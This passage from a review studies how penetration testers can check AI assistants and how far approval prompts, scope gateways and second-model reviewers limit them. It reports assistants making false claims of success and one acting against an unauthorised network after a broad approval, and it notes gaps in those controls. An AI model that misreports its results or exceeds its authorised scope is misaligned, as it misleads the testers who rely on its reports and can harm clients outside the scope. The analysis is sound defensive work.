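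*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The paper suggests software that finds and highlights such contradictions. But a more capable model may contradict itself less often while still being wrong.

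*Is That Clear?* notes that explanations and sources may also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, follow-up questions uncovered missing findings and errors in reports. Better explanations could therefore help testers check an assistant's claims but make them less likely to ask what it left out.

A useful explanation of an attack path would tie each assumption to the exact piece of output that supports it. A tester could then check a software version in seconds without reconstructing the whole argument. *AI Watchdog* describes a similar approach in data analysis, where researchers broke an AI's work into smaller goals and assumptions that people could edit, which helped them verify and steer the work. A claim that something is absent is harder to tie to specific output, because no single line can show that no route exists.

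### Information without a recommendation

An assistant could also report what it has found without suggesting what to do. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even cognitive forcing centres on the machine's recommendation, because the explanations cover only the option the machine chose. The paper proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, which helps people assess the possibilities they are considering. A tester who suspected a certain weakness would ask the assistant for the evidence for and against it, then make the judgement themselves.

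The review by Onnasch and colleagues gives this idea some support, since automation failures seemed to do the most harm once aids chose actions. But an aid that only supplies information can still be wrong.

Testers who now delegate whole goals would have to choose every direction themselves and would lose suggestions they might not have thought of. A less demanding version would have the assistant present its evidence first and give its recommendation only after the tester had considered that evidence. Yu and colleagues tested neither version.

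### Reproducing results and linking claims to evidence

Reproducing a result before reporting it is the most direct check on a false claim of success. In two of the runs that Yu and colleagues describe, repeating a test led the assistant to correct its report. These cases show that the check can find errors, but not what share of them it would catch.

Reproduction takes time, though the assistant can do some of the work cheaply. Model fees for the assisted group were roughly 50 yuan ($7.50) per tester for a full day, about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants. The main expense is paying someone to judge whether the repeated test proves the claim. An assistant that misread the evidence once may misread it again, so a simple external test, such as the Linux benchmark's automatic check for root access, is better wherever one exists.

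If the client has forbidden the action that would prove a result, the report can say that nobody has demonstrated the full attack.

Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each security claim to the actions and results that support it. Structured report templates and explicit definitions of a finding had not been enough to keep unsupported claims out of the reports. The effect of sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests that such links could help, but Yu and colleagues did not test them.

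A link shows where the evidence is, but the reader still has to judge whether it proves the claim. When ARTEMIS incorrectly classified a redirect as a successful login, a link to the server's response would have led to real evidence of the redirect. The reader would still have needed to recognize that the redirect didn't show a successful login.

Yu and colleagues also propose that tools track the access and capabilities a test has already established, to help testers choose between attack paths. During privilege escalation, such a record could also stop later steps from relying on unconfirmed rights, provided that it separated confirmed rights from those the assistant merely reported.

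### Reopening routes that looked hopeless

If the assistant finds no remaining route, a tester can check that result by going back to the routes it dismissed. Yu and colleagues do not formally recommend this, but it worked for several of their testers, including the one who asked for a broader search. As with reproduction, there was no comparison group, and extra searches that found nothing would not be memorable.

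The way a tester prompts the assistant may affect whether it changes course. The assistant changed or widened its line of attack 45% of the time after testers gave it a direction, but only 18% of the time after they asked for an update, an explanation or verification. This is partly a matter of definition, because people give directions in order to change something and ask for updates for many reasons. Still, telling the assistant to try specific routes is likely to achieve more than asking whether it is sure.

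Returning to a dismissed route takes time from other routes, and some routes should be dropped. One tester moved the assistant away from a web application where it had stalled, and the assistant then got into the internal network through another application. The agent that Yu and colleagues ran without a tester kept working on the application where the first attempt had stalled and never reached an internal system.

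A list of dismissed routes would help testers decide which ones to reopen. For each route, the list could record whether the assistant tried it and failed, never tried it, or rejected it as out of scope. Testers would need to review the list while they still had time to act on it. By the checking rule, the routes most worth reopening are those where the assistant did little work and a missed weakness would seriously harm the client.

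### Approval prompts and technical limits on scope

Many tools could ask for approval before each action, but people may approve without checking. In Skitka's experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it had no effect on their errors. Unlike that word, a request for approval requires a response, but if nearly every request is harmless, learned carelessness could make the response automatic.

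The records of Yu and colleagues suggest another weakness in relying on the assistant to ask at the right moments. Only 6.7% of testers' interventions set limits or stopped work when they were responding to the assistant, compared with 39.1% when they intervened on their own initiative. About five-sixths of all such restrictions came when the assistant had not asked for anything. Perhaps it paused mainly over reasonable proposals, so testers had little to forbid. Even so, relying on it to ask would have missed most of the occasions when testers wanted to restrict it.

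An approval can also cover more than the tester intended. Yu and colleagues point out that one broad instruction can trigger a series of actions against several targets. An assistant can even treat an approval as permission to act outside the scope of the test, as one did when a tester picked an unauthorised network from a list.

Approval prompts may still be useful for rare and dangerous actions, especially if they show the exact target beside the relevant line of the scope. Yu and colleagues recommend building limits into the system where software can enforce them. Software outside the model could check each action against a list of authorised targets, or a network gateway could block connections to anything not on the list. Either would work even when the tester was not watching and the assistant was no longer following its instructions.

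A mistake in the list of permitted machines could block legitimate work or allow something forbidden. A gateway on the tester's side may also miss traffic that starts from a client machine the tester already controls, so the client might have to block some connections within its own network. Rules about actions are harder to enforce than rules about addresses, and the list cannot stop a destructive operation on a permitted machine.

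Yu and colleagues did not test these limits. One of their survey respondents described their boundary controls as fairly mature but still reported problems during long tasks, especially where a client's business had to keep running. This is one account, and it does not specify the controls. Blocking a connection is still the most promising remedy for an assistant that tests a forbidden network without asking, because it does not rely on human attention.

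### A second model as reviewer

Another language model could take over when people tire of checking, but Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models can have their own automation bias. They asked models to judge whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and gave them notes from a code analysis program. Some notes wrongly described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing. The study included 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations from four vendors.

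False assurances did more harm than false warnings. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable code when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. False warnings raised its accuracy on safe code from 67% to 79%. The model's answers suggest that a warning often led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance led it to move on.

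Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison with seven other models. False assurances significantly reduced how often four of them detected vulnerable code, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. One of the seven was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that assisted the testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Its detection of vulnerable code did not fall significantly, but it disputed false warnings in 75% of its answers and false assurances in only 39%.

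Reviewing a penetration test differs from checking code, and a model could disprove the false notes by reading the code. But if the same tendency applies, a second model would examine claims that a weakness exists more carefully than claims that none does. It would help with exaggerated findings but be least reliable on false claims that no escalation route remains, which testers may also be most likely to accept. Bono's analysts showed a similar pattern when the phishing agent wrongly called an attack harmless.

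Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the code used to develop the idea. On new code, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help either, so links to evidence may not be enough.

Asking the model to check each claim separately, then showing it which claims the code contradicted, worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% on new code, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests to the model. It might also be less effective where a reviewer has no equivalent of the code to consult, because a reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary cannot discover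 a route that the summary leaves out.

### Matching checks to errors

In the table, "tested with testers" means the evidence comes from individual cases in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which did not compare testers who used the check with those who did not. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks.

| Check | Wrong output it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
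| Practice with the assistant's failures | Any kind included in the practice | Tested elsewhere: less complacency, but the benefit may be narrow |
| Teaching people about the two errors | Steps that will not work, false claims of success | Tested elsewhere: fewer commission errors, no effect on omission errors |
| Accountability for accuracy | All four, if an audit covers missed routes | Tested elsewhere: mixed results |
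| A second person watching | All four in principle | Tested elsewhere: no significant benefit |
| Cognitive forcing | Steps that will not work, false verdicts | Tested elsewhere: mixed results, and less use of good advice |
| Stated uncertainty | Steps that will not work, false verdicts | Tested elsewhere: less reliance, but little gain in discernment |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Steps that will not work, false claims of success | Tested elsewhere: helpful when they make checking cheaper |
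| Information without a recommendation | Steps that will not work, false verdicts | Only proposed in this form |
| Reproducing results | False claims of success | Tested with testers: errors found in single cases |
| Linking claims to evidence | False claims of success | Only proposed for penetration tests; sources helped elsewhere |
| Reopening dismissed routes | False verdicts | Tested with testers: new routes or weaknesses found in single cases |
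| Approval prompts | Dangerous steps, proposals outside the scope | Only proposed; a "Verify" label had no effect elsewhere |
| Technical limits | Actions against systems outside the scope | Only proposed |
| A second model as reviewer | False claims of success more than false verdicts | Tested elsewhere: separate checks clearly helped one of two models |
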